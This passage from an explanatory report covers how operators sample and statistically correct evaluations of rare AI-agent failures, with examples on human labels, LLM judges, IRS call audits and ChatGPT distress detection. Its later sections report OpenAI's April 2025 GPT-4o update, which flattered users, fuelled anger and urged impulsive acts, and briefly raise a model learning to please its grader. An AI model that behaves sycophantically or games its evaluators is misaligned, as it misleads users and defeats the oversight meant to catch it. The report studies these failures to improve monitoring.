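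The separate limits are hard to combine. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when people add up several risks. If each of the five languages has equal traffic and a clean sample of 40, averaging their limits suggests the agent's overall rate could be as high as 7.2%. Treating the same 200 conversations as one sample lowers that limit to 1.5%.

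According to the paper, the rule is also awkward for comparisons because it applies only to groups with no cases. With the exact method, a language with one bad reply in 40 has an upper limit of 11.3%, compared with 7.2% for a language with none. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the bank would have no good reason to think the agent was ruder in the first language.

### Equal and unequal chances of selection

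The simplest design gives every conversation the same chance of selection, and it suits comparisons between two versions of an agent. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) randomly sampled conversations from each version of a customer-support agent in production, over the same period and regardless of outcome. The assessors read them in mixed order without knowing which version had written which.

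Choosing conversations by outcome could have biased that comparison, because the final version of the agent did worse than an older scripted bot on one available outcome and better on another. Its average customer rating was slightly lower (4.38 compared with 4.45), but a smaller share of its customers made contact again within 24 hours (21.9% compared with 25.6%).

A stratified sample divides the conversations into groups and draws a set number from each, which ensures that a small group gets enough readings. The sample then no longer resembles the traffic, so the operator has to weight it. Each conversation counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection, which is the number of conversations it stands for:

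estimated number of problems = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over all sampled conversations with the problem

Dividing this by the total number of conversations gives the overall rate. Statisticians call the method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

A recent audit of the US tax authority, the IRS, shows the effect of the weights. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) listened to 200 recordings from five telephone lines. They drew 100 from each of two departments, although one department had far more calls.

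| Telephone line | Calls | Recordings heard | Recordings with poor service | Calls that each recording stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance due | 1,321,714 | 50 | 8 | 26,434 |
| Underreported income | 75,519 | 50 | 10 | 1,510 |
| Individual accounts | 1,689,709 | 34 | 12 | 49,697 |
| National Taxpayer Advocate | 360,916 | 33 | 16 | 10,937 |
| Identity theft | 307,398 | 33 | 6 | 9,315 |

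The auditors found poor service in 52 of the 200 recordings, or 26%. Weighting each recording by the last column gives about 1.05 million calls with poor service, or 28%. The two rates are close only because service on the busiest lines was not very different from service on the others. If all 52 cases had been on the two lines with the smallest weights, the weighted rate would have been under 9%.

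TIGTA weighted the two departments but not the lines within them. It reports a rate of 18% for the department that includes the first two lines, treating both lines as equally busy. Weighting each line by how busy it is lowers this to 16%. The same correction raises the other department's rate from 34% to 35%, so the two changes almost cancel out in the total.

Most of the 52 calls had problems such as dropped connections and long holds. Only seven had discourteous service, which the auditors defined to include technical jargon and background noise as well as rudeness. TIGTA doesn't report which lines the seven calls came from, so outside readers can't weight them. If the 200 recordings were a simple random sample, the estimated rate of discourteous service would be 3.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 7.1%.

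### Complaints

Reading the conversations that customers complain about takes little work, and each complaint includes the customer's own account of what went wrong, but few people complain. *Limited Testing Shows Taxpayers Generally Received Courteous and Professional IRS Telephone Service* (2025) describes a review that TIGTA carried out after receiving nearly 250 complaints in five months. TIGTA staff listened to a random sample of 831 calls from five telephone lines and found discourteous service in 51, or 6%.

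That 6% is also unweighted. A Spanish-language line supplied 27% of the sample but only 6% of all calls, while the main accounts line supplied 39% of the sample and 68% of all calls. Depending on which lines the 51 calls came from, the weighted rate could be from 1.4% to 10.5%, before allowing for sampling error. Even the lowest rate would mean more than 32,000 discourteous calls in two months. Callers may also have complained directly to the IRS, but the inspectorate evidently heard about very few of these calls.

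Surveys after the call have a similar gap. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #3* points out that the IRS survey misses some unsuccessful calls because callers who are cut off never reach it. It also criticises the agency's chatbot and voicebot surveys for providing too little detail to identify what went wrong. They ask whether the user was satisfied, found the bot easy to use and got help.

Drug safety monitoring has the same difficulty. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. For the same reason, the bank shouldn't treat a fall in complaints as proof that its agent has become kinder.

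### Selection by signals

Software can also search every conversation for signs of trouble. Since 2017, Social Security staff have searched recorded calls by length and by words and phrases in their transcripts, such as derogatory terms. From March 2020 to June 2021, they referred 9,334 of the calls they found to regional managers. One employee had answered 3,485 of these. The monthly totals rose and fell with how much time staff had to search, so they were a poor measure of how often callers received bad service.

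The best test of such signals for AI agents is by Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*. Their software, which uses no language model, looks for customers who rephrase, correct the agent, ask for a human or say thank you, and for agents that repeat themselves. It also checks the log of the agent's actions for failures and loops.

The researchers used records from τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. They drew 100 records at random, 100 with at least ten customer messages, and 100 that ranked highly on the signals. Three annotators read all 300 without knowing how each had been chosen. They called a record informative if it gave a developer enough evidence for at least one plausible idea about how to improve the agent.

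| How the records were chosen | Informative | 95% interval | Informative, task failed | Informative, task succeeded | Main issue was the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 54% | 44% to 64% | 76% | 41% | 23 of 100 |
| At least ten customer messages | 74% | 64% to 82% | 84% | 50% | 28 of 100 |
| Signals | 82% | 73% to 89% | 96% | 67% | 31 of 100 |

Signals clearly beat random selection. A reviewer using them would read an average of 1.22 records to find an informative one, instead of 1.85. Their lead over the length filter could be due to chance (p = 0.232). However, the length filter did well partly because 70% of the records it chose were failed tasks, compared with 52% for signals and 37% for random selection. When Chen and colleagues adjusted all three samples to the same mix of failures and successes, signals led 78% to 63%.

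The annotators often disagreed about which records were informative. One marked 57% of the records as informative and another marked 74%, and the researchers describe the agreement between annotators as moderate. The majority labels can still be used to compare the three methods, since the annotators couldn't favour any method.

The last column is the most relevant to tone and empathy. Most of the informative records were about the agent's actions, such as using the wrong tool. Signals found 31 records in which the conversation itself was the main issue, and random selection found 23. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the study doesn't establish that signals are much better than random selection at finding such problems. The annotators may also have undercounted these problems, because they could give only one main reason and gave priority to faulty actions when those had caused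 the failure.

### Polite replies that miss the point

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their signals would miss replies that are fluent but wrong, and frustration that customers don't put into words. The bank's worst replies could easily be like this. When the agent tells the bereaved customer to sign for a card on a day she will be away, she might answer "OK, thanks". The software would count this as a sign of satisfaction and might select the conversation as a good example.

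Signals would work if the customer with a flight the next day objected, because the software looks for corrections such as "I told you I'm flying tomorrow." The three identical apologies another customer received would be harder to detect, because they came on different days and the software can detect repetition only within a single conversation. The customer whose agent agreed that the branch had punished him would probably thank the agent warmly, leaving no objection for the software to detect.

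A more elaborate method has similar limits. In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) score conversations by combining repetition, the agent's uncertainty about its own words, and mismatches between successive messages. The score gives extra weight to the worst moments, which is sensible because one bad reply can spoil a good exchange. But they designed and tested it to predict failed tasks, not poor tone. It measures repetition partly by shared words, so an agent could lower its score by rewording the same empty apology.

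Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, describe several other methods, each with its own weakness. Software can group similar conversations and pick some from each group, but the result depends on how it measures similarity. If it groups by topic, the reply that ignored the funeral will be grouped with ordinary questions about cards. Reviewers can choose unusually slow or long conversations, but these may have nothing wrong with them. An automated judge can also select conversations, but it tends to pick out the kinds of problems it can already detect. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend including some random conversations in every batch.

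### The problems that nobody flagged

Reading only flagged conversations reveals how many flags are right, but not how many problems went unflagged. Suppose the bank's judge flags 2,000 of the week's 100,000 conversations as cold. Reviewers read 200 of these, chosen at random, and agree that 50 are cold. They can then estimate that about 500 of the 2,000 flagged conversations are cold.

The judge's sensitivity is 100% if it missed no cold conversations and 10% if it missed 4,500, but the 2,000 flagged conversations would look the same either way. In the second case, the bank might improve its agent on the flagged conversations and see the number of flags fall, but never learn that most of the cold replies were of a different kind.

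The remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations too. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, which send low-confidence replies to experts, do something similar when they add a random share of the confident ones. Suppose the bank's reviewers read 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged conversations and find five cold ones. Each flagged conversation they read stands for 10, and each unflagged one stands for 98, so the estimated total is

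50 × 10 + 5 × 98 = 990

The estimated 990 cold conversations are about 1% of all conversations, and the judge flagged 500 of them, a sensitivity of about 51%. Without the weights, the 55 cold conversations that reviewers found among 1,200 would have given a rate of 4.6%, and the bank would have thought the problem more than four times as common as it was.

The sensitivity estimate is rough. Five cases in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between 0.16% and 1.16%, so the judge may have missed from 160 to 1,140 cold conversations. Even if it caught exactly 500, its sensitivity could be between 30% and 76%. More than 90% of the uncertainty in the total comes from the unflagged conversations. An operator that wants to know the overall rate should therefore read mostly unflagged conversations, while one that needs examples to fix will find them faster among the flagged ones.

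Estimates from small samples of unflagged conversations can be very unstable. If the reviewers could read only 200 conversations, half of them flagged and half unflagged, each unflagged one would represent 980, so a single cold reply among them would add 980 to the estimated total. If they read 200 unflagged conversations and found no problems, the upper 95% confidence limit from the rule of three would still be about 1,470 missed cases.

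To calculate weights, the bank also needs to know each conversation's chance of selection, so it should record this when it draws the sample. If it always reads complaints and adds a random sample, a conversation with a complaint has a selection chance of 1 and should count only once, even if the random draw also picks it. The simplest way to avoid mistakes is to put every conversation in exactly one group before drawing any.

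Some conversations have no chance of being selected. Of the British contact centres in ContactBabel's survey that record calls, a third record only some of them, and weighting can't make up for the missing calls. The survey also describes supervisors who search for calls that meet certain criteria and listen only to those with "significant coaching value". This may be a good way to train staff, but it can't be used to estimate how often customers receive a cold reply, because nobody knows what chance the other calls had of being selected.

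## How far can human labels correct automated scores?

An operator that has people label a random sample of conversations can compare those labels with the automated judge's verdicts on the same conversations, measure how often the judge errs, and use the result to correct the judge's totals for the conversations nobody read. This correction works worst for rare problems.

### False alarms

Suppose the bank's agent sends a cold reply in 1% of its 100,000 weekly conversations, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The judge flags 800 of the 1,000 cold conversations. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000, which is 4,950. In total it flags 5,750 conversations, or 5.75%, and only 14% of those contain a cold reply.

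The same judge does much better when the problem is common:

| True share of cold replies | Share the judge flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

The flagged share also understates change. If cold replies doubled from 1% to 2% of all replies, the flagged share would rise by only 0.75 percentage points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge generally overstates rare outcomes and understates common ones. This judge switches from overstating to understating when the true share of cold replies passes 20%.

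A second judge could recheck the flagged conversations. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, 72% of the flags it confirmed would be right. But automated judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be much smaller.

### Recovering the true rate

If the bank knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one. Call the true share of cold conversations p. The judge's flags consist of the cold conversations it catches and its false alarms:

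share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

share flagged = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for p gives

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen introduced this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For the bank, the correction gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%.

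The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags cold and warm replies equally often. Such a judge's flags contain no information about the true rate.

The numerator is the weak point because it is a small difference between much larger numbers. If the specificity is really 96%, the same flags imply that 2.3% of conversations are cold. If it is really 94%, they imply −0.3%, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters far less, since a ten-point error in either direction only moves the estimate to 0.9% or 1.2%.

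The bank has to estimate specificity from its labels. Suppose people label 200 conversations as fine and the judge leaves 190 of them unflagged. The estimate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. Across that range, the number of cold conversations could be anywhere from zero to about 3,900 a week.

Epidemiologists know this difficulty well. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

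*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives the same warning about rare diseases in general. An early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, is a well-known example. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the survey team's revised estimates of the infection rate were 1.2% without demographic weights and 2.8% with them, while a reanalysis gave a range from 0% to 2.1%. The reanalysis estimated specificity at between 98.8% and 99.8%, and that one-point uncertainty was enough to leave the infection rate in doubt.

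Lee and colleagues apply the correction to automated judges and give an interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judges' sensitivity and specificity. They tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

They also ask when an operator should ignore the judge and count only the human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on the labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and GPT-4.1 mini did improve on them on an easier benchmark. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must exceed 85% for the correction ever to help, and 99% for it to help with a problem that occurs in 1% of conversations.

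### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that works for ratings as well as flags. Suppose the bank wants to know the average warmth of its replies on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge scores all 100,000 conversations, and its average is 4.60. People then score 200 conversations chosen at random. Their average is 3.95, while the judge's average on the same 200 is 4.65, so the judge is 0.70 points too lenient. The corrected average is 4.60 − 0.70, or 3.90:

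corrected average = judge's average on all conversations + (people's average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

This is slightly below the people's own average of 3.95 because the judge's scores suggest that the sample happened to contain better replies than usual. But if those scores are mostly noise, the adjustment is noise too. A tuned version of the method therefore starts from the people's average and uses only part of the adjustment:

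tuned average = people's average on the sample + weight × (judge's average on all conversations − judge's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. When automated scores are abundant, the best weight is the correlation between the judge's and the people's scores, multiplied by the ratio of the people's standard deviation to the judge's. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviations are equal, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 3.925.

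With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − r²) × (variance of the people's scores) / n

where r is the correlation and n is the number of labels. The judge's scores account for a share r² of the variation in the people's scores, and averaging over all 100,000 conversations removes nearly all of the uncertainty from that part. The rest depends on the 200 labels. Each label is therefore worth 1 / (1 − r²) labels used alone, which is about 1.6 for a correlation of 0.6 and 3.6 for a correlation of 0.85.

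The correction removes constant leniency, such as Badawi and colleagues found on empathy. The gain is limited, though, because their judges' scores for single replies correlated with clinicians' scores at only 0.47 to 0.50, which makes each human label as informative as about 1.3 labels used alone. The judge of customer complaints had a rank correlation of 0.83 on interactional fairness, which would make each label as informative as roughly three.

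The judge catches 80% of the bank's cold replies, but the correlation between its flags and human labels is only 0.32. The table shows how many conversations people would have to label to estimate the 1% rate to within half a percentage point, assuming unlimited automated verdicts.

| Method | Conversations to label |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 13,300 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 7,600 |
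| Human labels alone | 1,520 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1,365 |
| Human labels, with extra ones from flagged conversations | 615 |

The first two methods are much worse than using the human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the labelled conversations were cold. The tuned method saves about 10% of the labels. The bank would gain far more by using the judge's flags to help choose which conversations people read. The last row assumes that about 31% of the labels go to flagged conversations and the rest to unflagged ones, and that the bank weights the results accordingly. The sample must include unflagged conversations so that the estimate covers cases the judge missed.

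Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large random samples, even basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using a tenth of the votes as labels in each of 1,000 random splits. In some cases, the 90% intervals from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. Intervals from tuned prediction-powered inference contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it but were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100.

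In this test, though, the tuned method added little precision beyond what the human labels gave on their own. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, and the usual formula for those votes alone gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, had a Youden's J of 0.14 to 0.46. The correction removed their bias, but the judges were so weak that their scores added little information to the votes.

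### Why a judge can at most halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, when scores are yes-or-no and the labels come from a random sample, no unbiased method using the same judge and labels can have lower variance than the tuned estimate.

Their main result concerns a judge that is no better than the agent it judges. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the agent's replies are good, the squared correlation between verdicts and human labels is at most 0.5. Even unlimited automated verdicts can then at most halve the number of human labels needed.

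When a judge makes at least as many errors as there are bad replies to find, combining its scores with human labels makes each label worth less than two labels used alone. For example, if an agent fails in 10% of conversations and the judge is wrong in 10%, the judge might catch every failure but also flag an equal number of good replies. The squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is then 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels used alone. With this kind of judge, the value of each label approaches two as failures become rarer but never reaches it.

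Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on a multiple-choice exam and on the paired chatbot replies of MT-Bench. With yes-or-no scores, each human label combined with the judge's scores was worth less than two human labels alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty raised this value a little. The value then slightly exceeded two for one model that was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for models close to the judge's level or above it.

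It is less obvious whether the assumption holds for empathy. On a multiple-choice exam, answering and judging are nearly the same task, so it is natural to compare the judge's ability with the agent's. For empathy, the theorem compares the share of the judge's verdicts that match people's labels with the share of the agent's replies that people accept. The bank's agent avoids coldness in 99% of conversations and its judge is right in just under 95%, so the limit applies even if the judge could write much better condolences than the agent. For the limit not to apply, the judge would have to be wrong in fewer than 1% of conversations.

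The assumption is more likely to fail when the agent is poor. If people accept only 60% of an agent's replies and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, each human label is worth 2.7 labels used without the judge. When replies are rated on a scale, the value of a label can also exceed the limit, as the complaint judge's correlation suggests, though this is probably less likely for one competent agent than for the seven agents of uneven quality in that study.

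Disagreement among experts also limits how much an automated judge can help. A judge's scores could correlate with a single expert's at about 0.76 at best, and even then each human label would be worth only about 2.4 labels used without the judge. Dorner and colleagues did not study empathy ratings, but most correlations measured so far imply savings smaller than their limit.

### Distress signals in ChatGPT

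Very large services have the same problem with much rarer events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of serious distress and how much an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of the company's guidelines.

| Signal | Users in a week | Messages | Fall in poor responses, live traffic | Fall in poor responses, clinicians' ratings |
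| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 42% |

For suicide, the share of users is based on explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures considerably, and that it has to accept false positives to detect a useful share of cases. Among a million messages, for example, about 100 would show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would find 80 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Even at 99.99% specificity, a drop of 0.01 percentage points would add about 100 false alarms, as many as there are real cases. OpenAI publishes no intervals for its rates and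 no sensitivity or specificity for its detectors, so outsiders can't correct the rates.

The last two columns can't confirm each other either. The live-traffic figures compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o on conversations chosen for their difficulty. Both comparisons showed an improvement, which is encouraging, but the clinicians' ratings don't show whether the 65% and 80% figures are right.

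Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and how much depends on how common undesirable responses were, which OpenAI doesn't report. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if each clinician approved half of the responses, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each approved 80%. Labels with that much disagreement are a weak standard for correcting an automated judge.

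OpenAI also reports that the share of acceptable responses in difficult mental-health conversations rose from 27% to 92%, according to automated graders. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built this test around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Some of the gain could come from this choice of cases, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. The company also used the same written guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the model might learn to give responses that score well with the grader and that clinicians wouldn't approve. Only new labels from clinicians on the new model's responses could show whether that happened.

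### Errors that labels can't correct

Human labels can correct automated scores only on the questions that reviewers were asked. If the bank's reviewers mark only coldness, they will pass the reply "They clearly did this to punish you", and so will the judge. The judge's measured error on such replies will be zero, however many the bank labels. Reviewers can also miss problems when they label single messages. In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI noted that signs of risk can be subtle or spread across several messages, so a person who reads only one of those messages could miss the risk just as the judge does.

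Correcting the average score doesn't fix the scores of individual conversations. If the judge gives a 5 both to a thoughtful reply and to the bank's third identical apology, subtracting the average leniency of 0.70 leaves both at 4.3. Similarly, the bank may learn from correcting for false alarms that about 1% of conversations are cold, but each flag still has only a 14% chance of being right.

An operator can try to improve individual scores by removing a known bias, such as a preference for long replies, but this can make the scores less accurate if people share the preference for good reason. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the length of machine-written summaries correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores. Removing the judge's preference for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Before penalising long condolences, the bank should check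 whether its customers find them more caring than short ones.

Human labels also can't correct errors that the labellers make themselves. Suppose reviewers recognise 77% of cold replies, the rate at which Social Security managers caught errors, and wrongly call 1% of the other replies cold. If 1% of replies are actually cold, reviewers would label 1.76% as cold, and more than half of those labels would be false alarms.

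### A new judge, agent or set of users

A change of judge is the easiest to handle. If the agent and its users are unchanged, the old human labels are still valid. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the operator can run the new judge on conversations that people have already labelled. The operator needs to do this even when switching to a newer model from the same company, since the audio judge that Sayyad and colleagues tested gave much lower scores after one such switch.

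A new version of the agent needs its own labels. Suppose the bank introduces a more formal agent that, like the old one, is cold in 1% of conversations. The judge wrongly flags some formal conversations as cold, so its specificity falls from 95% to 93% and it now flags 7.7% of conversations. If the bank corrects this figure with the old error rates, it will conclude that 3.6% of conversations are cold and may withdraw an agent that is no colder than the old one.

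Fiedler shows that such errors can reverse a comparison, using two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling right from wrong among Qwen's answers (a Youden's J of 0.38) than among Gemma's (0.09). Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7.

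Fiedler advises researchers to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J for each model, with intervals, and to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models. But a small difference in J doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was compatible with zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

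*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let those rates differ between kinds of output. The bank could use different rates for French and Korean, for example, but it would still need enough evidence about the judge's accuracy in each language.

A change in the users can make a problem more common even if the agent and judge stay the same. Suppose the bank labelled its sample in March, when 1% of conversations were cold, and the rate rises to 3% in December because more customers write about bereavements. The judge now flags 7.25% of conversations. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the 3%, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed and the bank knows them precisely. Tuned prediction-powered inference with the March labels gives only 1.2%, because it relies much more on those labels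 than on the judge's flags.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, while Chen and colleagues prefer the tuned method for its precision. The tuned method is the better choice when the labels come from the same traffic as the scores, but when they don't, the Rogan–Gladen correction can tolerate a change in prevalence. Bereaved customers may also write in ways that the judge scores less accurately, which would change its error rates and make both methods unreliable. Labelling a new random sample in December would avoid relying on the March results. In a sample of 200 conversations, the bank should expect about six cold ones instead of two, which would be a reason to label more.

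## Which problems have escaped review in deployed systems?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, after a review that included no test for flattery. The company then published two accounts that describe in unusual detail how the flattery got past automated tests, user ratings and expert testers.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

The update changed GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two accounts, explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The bank's agent would be sycophantic if it told the angry customer that his branch had clearly punished him.

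OpenAI trains such a model partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

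This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gives the simpler explanation that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

Four kinds of check came before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
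| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release tests included none of this work. Staff testers didn't name sycophancy, though some were worried about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good test results, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It now calls this decision "the wrong call".

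The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By Wednesday, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the fault was "a big story" and several journalists had contacted him about it. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up, but its accounts don't make clear how much public complaints, rather than its own monitoring, influenced the decision to restore the previous version.

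OpenAI then promised to treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. These are sensible commitments, but accounts written within days of the failure can't show whether they worked.

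### Tests, user ratings and testers' unease

None of OpenAI's release tests looked for flattery, so the case doesn't show that automated judges are unable to recognise it. It does show that good scores for other qualities, even for "personality", are not evidence about a quality that nobody measured. A judge given a specific question might have done better. In the study by Chi and colleagues, two judges matched experts reasonably well on whether a reply endorsed the user's account.

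The evidence against user ratings is stronger, because users judged the new version and preferred it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped train the model and were also one of the measures in the user trial. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a test of approval. A larger trial would have measured that approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have revealed the flattery.

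Yet user feedback also helped OpenAI discover the fault within three days of release. The company doesn't explain why feedback was misleading before the release and useful after it. One possible reason is that the full release reached far more people, some of whom described the problem in writing. A written complaint about flattery is hard to misread, whereas a thumbs up could come from a user who was flattered or one who was well advised.

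The testers did best in this case, but one success doesn't prove that their instincts are reliable. OpenAI doesn't report how many of them felt uneasy, or how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had felt uneasy about all five major updates OpenAI had made to GPT-4o in about a year, their unease about this one would not have been evidence of a problem.

Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault of manner, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is

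(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 23%

An operator that cancelled every such update would usually be wrong, but 23% is more than twice the original 10%, which easily justifies spending a few days finding out what is bothering the testers. At the bank, the testers could pose as customers who are mistaken about something and see whether the agent agrees with them.

### Rare conversations that users liked

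The ChatGPT update's problems were easy to notice because they affected so many people at once. In the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for much rarer failures. They searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

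A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and kept about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the severity of each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, agreeing with a mistaken statistic would be mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations.

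Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, or roughly 1,150, 700 and 250 conversations in the whole sample. A reviewer reading 200 random conversations would have a 14% chance of seeing at least one severe case of distorted beliefs. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

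These rates are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for circumstances that might increase the risk, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. Reaching 96% is easy on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the check also doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

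Fifty conversations are far too few to check a rate of 1 in 1,300. Even if the classifier's specificity were 99.96%, half its severe flags for distorted beliefs could be wrong, and it may also have missed many cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step alone discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

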